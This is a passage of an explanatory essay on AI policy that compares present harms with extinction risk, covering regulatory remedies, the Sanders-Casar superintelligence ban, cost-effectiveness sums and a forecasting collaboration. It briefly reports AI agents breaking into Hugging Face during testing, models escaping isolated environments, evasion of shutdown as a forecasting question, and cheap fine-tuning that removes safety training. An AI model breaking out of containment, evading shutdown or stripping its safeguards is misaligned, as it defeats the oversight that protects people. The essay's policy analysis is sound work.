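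AI executives have also found the argument useful. According to Swoboda and his co-authors, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in 2024 that AI's current problems deserved our full attention and was sceptical about futuristic predictions. Meta opposed SB 1047 the same year. So a company can gain from dismissing extinction risk as well as from warning about it, and anyone who distrusts Altman's warnings because he sells AI has the same reason to distrust Clegg's reassurance.

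Bender isn't responsible for what Sankar or Clegg does with a similar argument, but present harms can also become a distraction if people raise them to defeat a law on extreme risk and then lose interest in them. The easiest way to tell whether a speaker is doing this is to ask which new duties on AI companies they would support. Bender has a long answer, and The Nation's columnist, who also thinks that future dangers get too much attention, would go further and nationalise the companies.

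### Why motive doesn't settle the question

A roofer who tells you that your roof is about to collapse will profit if you believe him, but he may also be right. His interest is a good reason to have someone else inspect the roof, but it doesn't show that the roof is sound.

The same applies to Anthropic. If every executive were using extinction to sell shares, Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 per cent would be worthless as testimony, but the danger would be the same. Phillips makes this point to his fellow socialists, writing that the plausibility of criti-hype "should not substitute for examining evidence". The argument also counts against people who fear extinction. Coxon's sacrifice shows that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that the danger is real, because sincere people are often wrong.

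Independent evidence about AI is hard to get because the companies control access to their most capable models. METR and Redwood Research could investigate the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI invited them. Anthropic has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, according to Mowshowitz. The value of their findings will depend on whether they can choose what to test and publish results that Anthropic dislikes. The same access would help outsiders check the companies' claims about present harms, where the companies much more obviously benefit from a reassuring answer.

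## Where the remedies agree and where they conflict

People who disagree about what inspectors would find at AI companies can still agree that outsiders should inspect them. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, dismiss the autumn's coverage of extinction as a "distracting media frenzy". But they think a powerful enough model might escape from even the best isolated environment anyone can build today, and they want policymakers to oversee how companies run their experiments. Someone who shares Evan Hubinger's fear of extinction could support the same oversight.

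### The two lists of 2023

The pause letter, which Daily Nous reprinted, and DAIR's reply to it both contain a list of requests.

| Request | Pause letter | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Marking of synthetic media | Yes | Yes |
| Liability or accountability for harm that AI causes | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosure of training data and model architecture | No | Yes |
| Rules against exploitative labour | No | Yes |
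| A say for the people AI affects most | No | Yes |
| Outside audits and certification | Yes | No |
| Tracking of large computing facilities | Yes | No |
| Public money for technical safety research | Yes | No |
| A halt to training | Yes, for at least six months above the level of GPT-4 | No |

Only two requests appear on both lists, and the two groups made them for somewhat different reasons. The letter proposed watermarks partly to trace leaked models, while Gebru and her colleagues wanted people to know when they were looking at synthetic media.

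Most of the remaining differences are omissions. The reply contains no argument against audits, and an auditor would find it hard to work without the documentation it recommends. The disagreement over the halt is more serious, because Gebru and her colleagues wanted to debate what companies should build and objected to a debate about how fast they should go.

The Center for AI Safety showed in June 2023 how much the lists could overlap. Shortly after publishing the extinction statement, it endorsed three measures in *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*. Two of them, legal liability for harm and scrutiny of AI systems from development onwards, came from the AI Now Institute, a sharp critic of the industry. The third, human oversight of automated systems, came from the draft of the EU's AI Act.

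### Measures that work on both kinds of harm

An auditor with access to a model can swap the names on a set of CVs to see whether the ranking changes, then check whether the model will help someone design a pathogen. A single legal right of access would allow both tests, but they need different experts, because a statistician who finds discrimination in hiring software may know nothing about viruses. The California Assembly's analysis of AI legislation distinguishes automated decision systems, which can repeat the bias in historical data, from frontier models, which fail in other ways.

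The tests also need to happen at different times. AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, so an audit just before release would have come too late. But a hiring system's bias can depend on what an employer tells it, so nobody can fully check for bias until employers use the system.

Liability gives companies a reason to prevent even the harms that regulators didn't foresee. Some people worried about extreme risk support it, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* reported on a Senate bill that would establish it for AI. Liability works best when a victim can show who caused the damage, as Hugging Face could. It is poorly suited to harms that victims never notice and to catastrophes too large for any company to pay for.

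Incident reporting lets investigators learn from small failures before there is a large one. JB Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen complained in September that the United States had "no agency capable of investigating serious AI incidents", according to Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'*. MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that companies are looking into tens of thousands of cases in which their experiments went wrong, so such an agency would have many cases to investigate. It could also help fill gaps in knowledge about present harms, provided that the law doesn't count only near-catastrophes as incidents.

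Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, wants to go further. According to Common Dreams, he told the journalist Stephen Witt that the law should require all AI researchers to post information about their training runs in a public database that anyone could monitor in real time. If the entries described the training data, Gebru and her colleagues would get much of the disclosure they asked for. But a detailed account of how to train a dangerous model could also help somebody copy it.

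Whistleblower protection helps with both kinds of harm because an engineer may be the only person willing to reveal that a company hid a failed bias test or an AI agent's escape. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, lists such protection among its provisions. A law worded to cover only employees would leave out contractors such as OpenAI's data labellers in Nairobi.

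People who support the same measure can still disagree about the bill that contains it. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have combined a freeze on some state laws with twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

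The same two representatives' FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in November, Trahan proposed that states keep any law more protective than the federal one. That proposal would remove one of the main reasons people worried about present harms have to oppose federal audits.

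### Open weights

A company can publish a model's weights, the numbers it adjusted during training, so that anyone with suitable computers can run the model and change it. This spreads power, because a hospital or a small country can use the model without asking permission, and no supplier can cut off their access, as Microsoft did to an Israeli military unit. Speakers of Dhivehi could adapt the model to their language, and researchers could look for bias without the company's invitation.

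Releasing a model's weights also spreads whatever dangerous abilities the model has, and the company can't recall them. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish spent less than $200 to remove the training that made Meta's models refuse harmful requests.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues reply that we should measure marginal risk, meaning how much an open model adds to what people can already do with search engines, closed models and other tools. They found that existing research was insufficient to assess it. This is a good reason not to ban open models in general, but the marginal risk grows with a model's capabilities. It would be much larger for a model that finds unknown flaws in operating systems than for one that summarises web pages.

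So the conflict is mostly about the few most capable models, which companies could test before deciding whether to publish the weights. Supporters of DAIR's reply could accept that, because the transparency it calls for is documentation of data and architecture, which doesn't require giving anyone a working copy of the model.

### Licences and a single project

A licence lets a regulator stop a dangerous release before anyone gets hurt, which matters most when the damage would be irreversible. It also makes the company prove that its product is safe, and Gebru and her colleagues wrote that "the onus of creating tools that are safe to use" should be on companies.

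Critics of licensing object that it may protect large firms from competitors, which is the worry about regulatory capture discussed earlier. It would also give whoever runs the licensing agency a great deal of power. In a dispute like President Trump's with Anthropic over military and surveillance uses, a president might try to keep the company out of the market altogether. A high size threshold would protect start-ups, and a right of appeal to the courts would limit favouritism, but neither would fully solve the problem.

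Some people want to go beyond licensing and have a single national or international project build the most advanced AI. Companies hurry because they expect rivals to overtake them, whereas a single project could stop without being overtaken, and governments would have only one place to inspect. A U.S. Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, contains a hint of this idea. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department and require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request. According to LegisTrack's summary, it also raises the possibility of "national-level intervention" if AI approaches superintelligence.

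But whoever controlled the only project would have the kind of power that *AI-enabled coups* warns about, and no competitor to hold them back. Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, conclude that centralising would probably be a mistake, largely for this reason. They also think it is unclear whether centralising would slow the race, since China might respond by speeding up. Both study extreme risk, so here people worried about catastrophe reach the same conclusion as critics of concentrated power.

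An international inspection agency would be less dangerous than an international laboratory because it could check many projects without owning the most powerful system itself. Common Dreams describes an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that is popular in the industry and calls for the United States to lead in building an international regulator to deliberately slow AI development.

### Monitoring computing capacity

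Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are much harder to hide than software. A government could hardly enforce a licence or a pause without knowing where the chips are. According to the California Assembly's analysis, SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to identify their customers and be able to shut down any resources used to train an advanced model.

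The same powers would let the state, or a cloud company acting for it, watch a customer and switch off its computers. Cloud companies are already among the most powerful firms in AI. A threshold that exempts ordinary customers would reduce the intrusion, but someone would have to keep revising it as developers learn to get the same results from fewer chips. SB 1047 offered another partial answer, a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

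Monitoring data centres could also serve people who have other concerns about them. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would make data centres disclose their emissions and their energy and water use. Inspectors who count chips could collect those figures on the same visit.

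### Is resilience better than restriction?

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) opposes most attempts to restrict access to powerful AI. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly to new technology, and they think people can keep control of it during that time. They argue that keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands would require every capable developer in the world to cooperate, even as training became cheaper. Restricting access would also leave everyone dependent on a few companies' models, so a single flaw could cause damage everywhere.

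They recommend resilience instead, which means preparing society to limit damage and recover from it. Their example is phishing, messages that trick people into giving up passwords. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a shop or a fraudster, so training a model to refuse does little good. Email filters and secure browsers can block the fraud no matter who wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor also support incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Much of this would help people now, even if no catastrophe is coming.

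One reply is that defences take time. An AI system might find a flaw in minutes that a hospital needs months to repair. Anthropic at first gave only selected companies access to Mythos, which gave them a chance to fix their software before criminals had a similar tool. A temporary restriction can therefore make society more resilient. Recovery also has limits. An email filter is useful even if it lets one fraud in a hundred through, but millions of people could die the first time a defence against engineered pandemics fails.

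In the break-ins of July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had them, so the slow spread of AI through hospitals and offices offered no protection. Stronger security at both companies might have helped, which partly supports the case for resilience.

Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about centralisation still deserves weight, because if AI turns out to be a normal technology, a permanent system of control could increase inequality and prevent little harm. That is a reason to give restrictions an end date and fund defences now. According to the Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Senator Maria Cantwell's October outline for AI regulation, which covers "catastrophic risks and other AI harms", combines standards for developers with help for state and local governments to prepare their infrastructure.

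### The Sanders-Casar bill

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, said the bill was meant to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". This wording combines opposition to corporate power with fear of extinction.

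Sanders wrote in a column for *The Atlantic* that the industry's richest men are ready to let machines replace humanity, and he blamed transhumanism, according to Інше ТВ's *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026). Gebru and Torres also blame transhumanism, but they conclude that talk of apocalypse helps the companies, while Sanders concludes that the companies might cause one.

The bill has four main parts:

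- **A permanent ban.** Nobody could develop or deploy a system that exceeds human abilities "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to the sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.
- **A temporary pause.** Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune advanced systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its full staff and had written safety rules. The House version generally covers models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.
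- **Federal approval.** After the pause, companies would need authorisation to develop advanced models and approval to deploy them. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.
- **Penalties.** Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate.

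The definition of superintelligence changed before the sponsors introduced the bill. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had defined it to include systems that merely "match" human abilities across a broad range of tasks.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The day before the bill was introduced in the Senate, however, President Trump told the UN General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence," as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported.

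Gary Marcus had denied that AI will kill everyone, but he supports parts of the Sanders-Casar bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) backs a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary. He objects to a ban that is permanent and applies only in the United States. The sponsors respond to the second objection by seeking international agreements. The campaign group ControlAI drafted a similar bill in Britain, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely become law there.

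*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, raises a more technical objection. The bill also bans any system with a "precursor" trait that could lead to superintelligence, and the first trait listed is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. The bill's sponsors themselves said that current models can automate such research, so by their account the permanent ban may already cover systems that the temporary pause was meant to address.

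The bill would do less about present harms than the talk of oligarchs suggests. Its main provisions don't give data workers better pay or rejected applicants a right of appeal. Companies could keep selling models they have already released, and a pause would make it harder for new rivals to catch up. Unless the bill exempts repairs, the ban on modifying advanced systems could stop a company from correcting a biased model. Moving decisions from executives to a federal department would reduce the executives' power. But Bender and Hanna, who criticised Sanders for his interest in extinction, have reason to doubt that their concerns would come first.

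Both versions of the bill were still in committee in November, and they lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, with 56 of 100 senators, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is too few to end a filibuster or override a veto. Casar now wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, and hopes some Republicans will support it.

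Sanders had already connected the two concerns more closely in a bill he introduced in March 2026. It would halt the construction of large AI data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public. According to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, those laws would have to include federal safety reviews, protection for workers and the environment, and approval by local communities. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, cited the 2023 pause letter in support of the bill.

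The Senate, by contrast, voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would change federal permitting and add protections for electricity customers, according to Crowell & Moring. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) objects that the bill would speed up data-centre construction and override the few powers that local, state and tribal authorities have over the industry.

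Campaigners against data centres and people who fear extinction could oppose that bill together, but their goals differ somewhat. Much of the local opposition is about electricity costs and noise, as Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* points out. A town that rejects a data centre for those reasons gets what it wants even if the company builds it in another state and can train the same model there.

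## How the two priorities could be compared

Once the measures that help with both kinds of danger have enough money, a foundation with another million dollars still has to choose which danger to spend it on. It needs to know what the million would add to the work others already pay for, as well as which danger is worse. Extinction would be worse than any number of wrongful arrests, but if nobody knows how to make it less likely, the money would do more good preventing arrests like Robert Williams's.

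### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Around 2013 Holden Karnofsky, who was then advising donors at the charity evaluator GiveWell, began comparing causes by three criteria. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability is how much of the problem extra effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort other people are already making. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt turned the criteria into quantities that one can multiply:

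good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The percentages cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, measures the middle term by asking how much of a problem doubling the resources devoted to it would solve. For an easy problem, doubling might reduce the damage by 10 to 100 per cent, and for a hard one by only 1 per cent.

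The third term favours present harms if we go by the two largest budgets described earlier. An extra million dollars is a 0.1 per cent increase for Coefficient Giving's work on AI safety and a 1 per cent increase for Humanity AI. If equal percentage increases solved equal shares of the two problems, the million would do more good on extreme risk only if that problem were more than ten times as large. But the two budgets are a poor measure of total effort, because courts, trade unions and journalists also work on present harms, and AI companies employ their own safety researchers.

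People can also count one fact several times. *The important neglected tractable framework* points out that a problem may still be serious because everyone has neglected it, and may still be easy to reduce because nobody has tried the most promising remedies. Someone could then use the fact that few people help data workers to give that cause a high score for importance, neglectedness and tractability.

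*Evaluation frameworks* suggests applying the criteria to the best available programme instead of to a whole cause. That suits this debate because "present harms" covers both faulty software at one benefits office and the structure of the world's cloud market. A million dollars might fix the software but have no noticeable effect on the cloud market.

### An invented example

Suppose the foundation has to choose between two programmes that cost the same. All the numbers here are invented.

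Programme A works on extinction risk. Assume there is a 1 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years, and that the programme removes one ten-thousandth of that chance. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths it averts is

8,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.0001 = 8,000

Programme B checks the software that a government uses to stop people's benefits. It has a 90 per cent chance of sparing 50,000 people a wrongful loss of benefits, so it spares an expected 45,000.

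To compare the programmes, the foundation has to decide how bad a wrongful loss of benefits is relative to a death. Programme A is better only if one such loss is less than 8,000 ÷ 45,000, or about 0.18, times as bad as a death. At $7 million a life, the value Shulman and Thornley used, that is about $1.2 million. Losing benefits can ruin someone, but few people would put the harm of a typical case that high, so A looks better.

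Now suppose the chance of extinction is 0.01 per cent. Programme A averts only 80 expected deaths, and the threshold falls to about 0.002 of a death, or $12,400. A wrongful loss of benefits could easily do that much harm to someone who then falls behind on the rent, so Programme B may be the better choice.

| Ten-year extinction risk | Share of the risk that A removes | Expected deaths A averts | A is better if one lost benefit is less bad than |
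|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 8,000 | 0.18 of a death, or $1.2 million |
| 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 80 | 0.002 of a death, or $12,400 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 80 | 0.002 of a death, or $12,400 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.8 | 0.00002 of a death, or $124 |

The result depends on two guesses, the probability of extinction and how much the programme would reduce it. Changing the assumptions about B makes much less difference. If B's chance of success were 50 per cent instead of 90, the first threshold would rise only from 0.18 to 0.32. An agency could also measure how well B worked by counting wrongful decisions before and after, but nobody could observe a fall of one ten-thousandth in the risk of extinction.

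The expected deaths can also give a misleading picture of what A does. Even in the first row, A has a one in a million chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. A foundation could accept every number and still think A is too close to Pascal's mugging. A longtermist would add future generations to the total, which could put A ahead in every row.

### Objections to such sums

The most obvious objection to comparing expected deaths is that the inputs are unreliable. Multiplying a guessed probability of extinction by 8 billion people gives a number that looks precise but is still a guess. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability is often the wrong way to describe the danger, because the uncertainty comes mainly from ignorance rather than chance.

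CSET illustrates this with a die. You know that one of its six sides has a star, and three more sides might have one. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, one in six is a reasonable answer. If they ask whether a star could come up, you might answer four in six. CSET recommends methods that report these two answers separately, as "belief" and "plausibility". In the invented example, a belief of 0.01 per cent and a plausibility of 1 per cent would mean that A averts between 80 and 8,000 expected deaths. The foundation can't decide what to do from that range alone, but the range shows how much of the answer depends on unknowns.

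Price's reply that people must use rough estimates when they can't avoid choosing also applies here. A foundation that gives its million to B without calculating anything has still acted as if A would achieve less, or as if something other than the total mattered more. Writing the numbers down lets other people see which assumption they disagree with.

*The realities of risk-cost-benefit analysis* (2015), a review in *Science*, similarly says that formal analysis can help people make decisions, provided they understand its limits. Those limits come from two kinds of judgement. Analysts make ethical judgements when they set the terms of the analysis, which in the example above included using deaths as the unit and leaving out future generations. They make scientific judgements when they carry it out, such as putting the chance of extinction at 1 per cent. Choosing "people wronged by a public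 authority" as the unit would have settled the comparison in B's favour before any calculation.

Another objection is that totals ignore who is harmed. The total is the same whether Programme B's 45,000 people have savings or are about to lose their homes. An analyst can partly correct for this by giving more weight to poor people's losses. Responsibility is harder to include. The sum treats a family that loses its income through a government's mistake the same as one that loses it in a flood, although only the first family has been wronged.

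Justice may therefore require governments and companies to repair known wrongs before they spend money on uncertain dangers. A driver who breaks a pedestrian's leg owes her compensation even if a malaria charity would do more good with the money. Similarly, the Australian government couldn't have justified keeping the money it wrongly demanded under Robodebt by promising to spend it on AI safety. People who use these frameworks are sometimes impatient with such concerns. A footnote in *Evaluation frameworks* calls the view that things other than consequences matter "incorrect and a major diversion".

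One better answer to the objection is that a duty to repair a wrong falls mainly on whoever committed it. A driver who injured someone should use his money to compensate the victim, but that duty doesn't determine how a foundation that injured nobody should spend its money. Governments are in a more difficult position because they cause some of the harm and are also responsible for protecting everyone from disasters.

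Another answer is that extinction risk can be an injustice too. If Stuart Russell is right that companies are playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, they are imposing that risk on people who never agreed to it and will get little of the profit. Those people would include the data workers and benefit claimants whom the critics want to protect.

A strict rule of repairing known wrongs first would also be hard to defend, because it would require a city to settle every claim against it before mending a dam that might burst. A more reasonable rule would put repair first unless the other danger is serious enough, which someone would have to estimate. The justice objection therefore limits how far people, and especially governments and companies, can rely on the calculation, but they still need estimates.

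### Two months of organised disagreement

The result depends heavily on the probability of extinction, so it would help to know what evidence could bring people's estimates closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute investigated this in a 2023 adversarial collaboration, in which worried participants and sceptics tried to identify what would settle their disagreement.

The sceptics and the worried participants tried to estimate the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The worried participants were specialists recommended by staff at Coefficient Giving, which paid for the project, and by others in the Effective Altruism movement. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the work, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

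The worried group's median estimate fell only from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose only from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, three of them because politicians and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously after GPT-4 came out, not because the sceptics had persuaded them. Misunderstanding probably does not explain the gap between the groups, since each could summarise the other's arguments well.

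Scholars who take part in adversarial collaborations sometimes change their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed participants and asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34 per cent reported a change, 24 per cent reported none, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. But most academic disputes concern something the two sides can test together, whereas researchers can't run an experiment on extinction.

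The institute also looked for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's estimates. A good crux has to be reasonably likely to change someone's mind. For example, a worried participant who starts at 25 per cent might give a 20 per cent chance to an event that would lower her estimate to 6.2 per cent. If the event doesn't happen, her estimate rises to 29.7 per cent. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is still 25 per cent, because she can't consistently expect to change her mind in a particular direction.

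The same rule limits how much the sceptics could expect their estimates to change. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently think there is more than a one in ten chance that they will later put it at 1 per cent or above.

The participants and organisers collected about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. The table shows the median probability of catastrophe each group said it would give if certain events happened by 2030. The groups' starting medians were 25 per cent and 0.1 per cent.

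| Event by 2030 | Worried group's estimate | Sceptics' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more | 28% | 1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers say their estimates have halved | 6% | 0.1% |
| Most people who have studied alignment carefully agree on a theoretical solution | 2% | 0.1% |
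| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 40% | 0.2% |
| American economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 0.1% |

The most informative question for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and safety researchers for the worried participants. Participants may simply defer to these people, but the Forecasting Research Institute thinks they would more likely take such a change as a sign of surprising new information. Paul Christiano and Neel Nanda are two of the five named researchers, and their warnings in the autumn of 2026 gave no sign that their worries had halved.

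METR's question was the best at bringing the groups together, but its effect would be small. The institute measured this effect using two participants whose estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap to about 21.5 points, a reduction of about 5 per cent. Almost all of the narrowing would come from METR not finding the dangerous abilities, which would lower the worried participant's estimate from 22.9 to 19.4 per cent. If METR did find them, her estimate would rise to 30.5 per cent while the sceptic's stayed near 0.2, widening the gap.

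The answer to this question would be "yes" only if an evaluator concluded that AI systems could avoid being shut down "in the wild", copy themselves and gain resources. The break-ins of July 2026 were closely related but did not settle the question, because people stopped the agents.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at more than 95 per cent of economically important mental work by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. Their risk estimates for the next thousand years were fairly close. The worried group gave a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics 30 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable.

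The groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried participants pointed out that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of less intelligent species, such as large mammals on most continents.

Forecasters' past accuracy doesn't yet show which assumptions to trust. On the tournament questions that the Forecasting Research Institute has checked, superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The next large set of answers is due in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance, and specialists 9 per cent, that Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

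### Facts, values and mixtures of the two

The gap matters less for some decisions than for others. One sceptic in the collaboration wrote that governments should respond the same way to a 1 per cent chance that 60 per cent of humanity would die as to a 25 per cent chance, since both were far too high. The institute asked both groups how likely AI was to kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics' median estimate was 1 per cent, and the worried group's was 32 per cent.

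If the sceptics' figure is right, a programme that removed one ten-thousandth of this risk would avert at least 4,800 expected deaths. It would be a better choice than programme B unless a wrongful loss of benefits was more than a tenth as bad as a death. So a sceptic about extinction could still fund work on extreme risk, if such a programme could reduce the risk by that much.

The collaboration can't show what a programme could achieve. Participants said how worried they would be if, for instance, the American government required tests of AI systems. But a participant who thought such a law would help might still become more worried after it passed, because its passage would suggest that AI had become dangerous enough to alarm Congress. These answers therefore don't measure what the law would achieve. Evidence on that would have to come from studying particular measures, for example by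 checking whether tests catch dangerous behaviour that engineers have deliberately planted in a model.

Evidence can answer other questions in the dispute, such as how many people wrongly lose benefits and how much a programme reduces that number. The distraction argument, as Swoboda and colleagues formalise it, also consists entirely of claims about facts. Whether anyone should stop talking about extinction is a separate question that depends partly on values.

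No experiment can show how many people losing their benefits would be as bad as one death, whether future generations should count, or whether a government must repair the wrongs it has done before it spends money guarding against a possible catastrophe. Two people can also agree that a programme has a one in a million chance of saving humanity but disagree about whether to fund it, because one wants to be fairly sure the money will help somebody.

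Forecasters and AI researchers have no special authority on how to weigh AI's current harms against the risk of extinction. A benefit claimant knows better than they do what it is like when payments stop, and she would also die in an extinction, so she has as much right to a say as they do.
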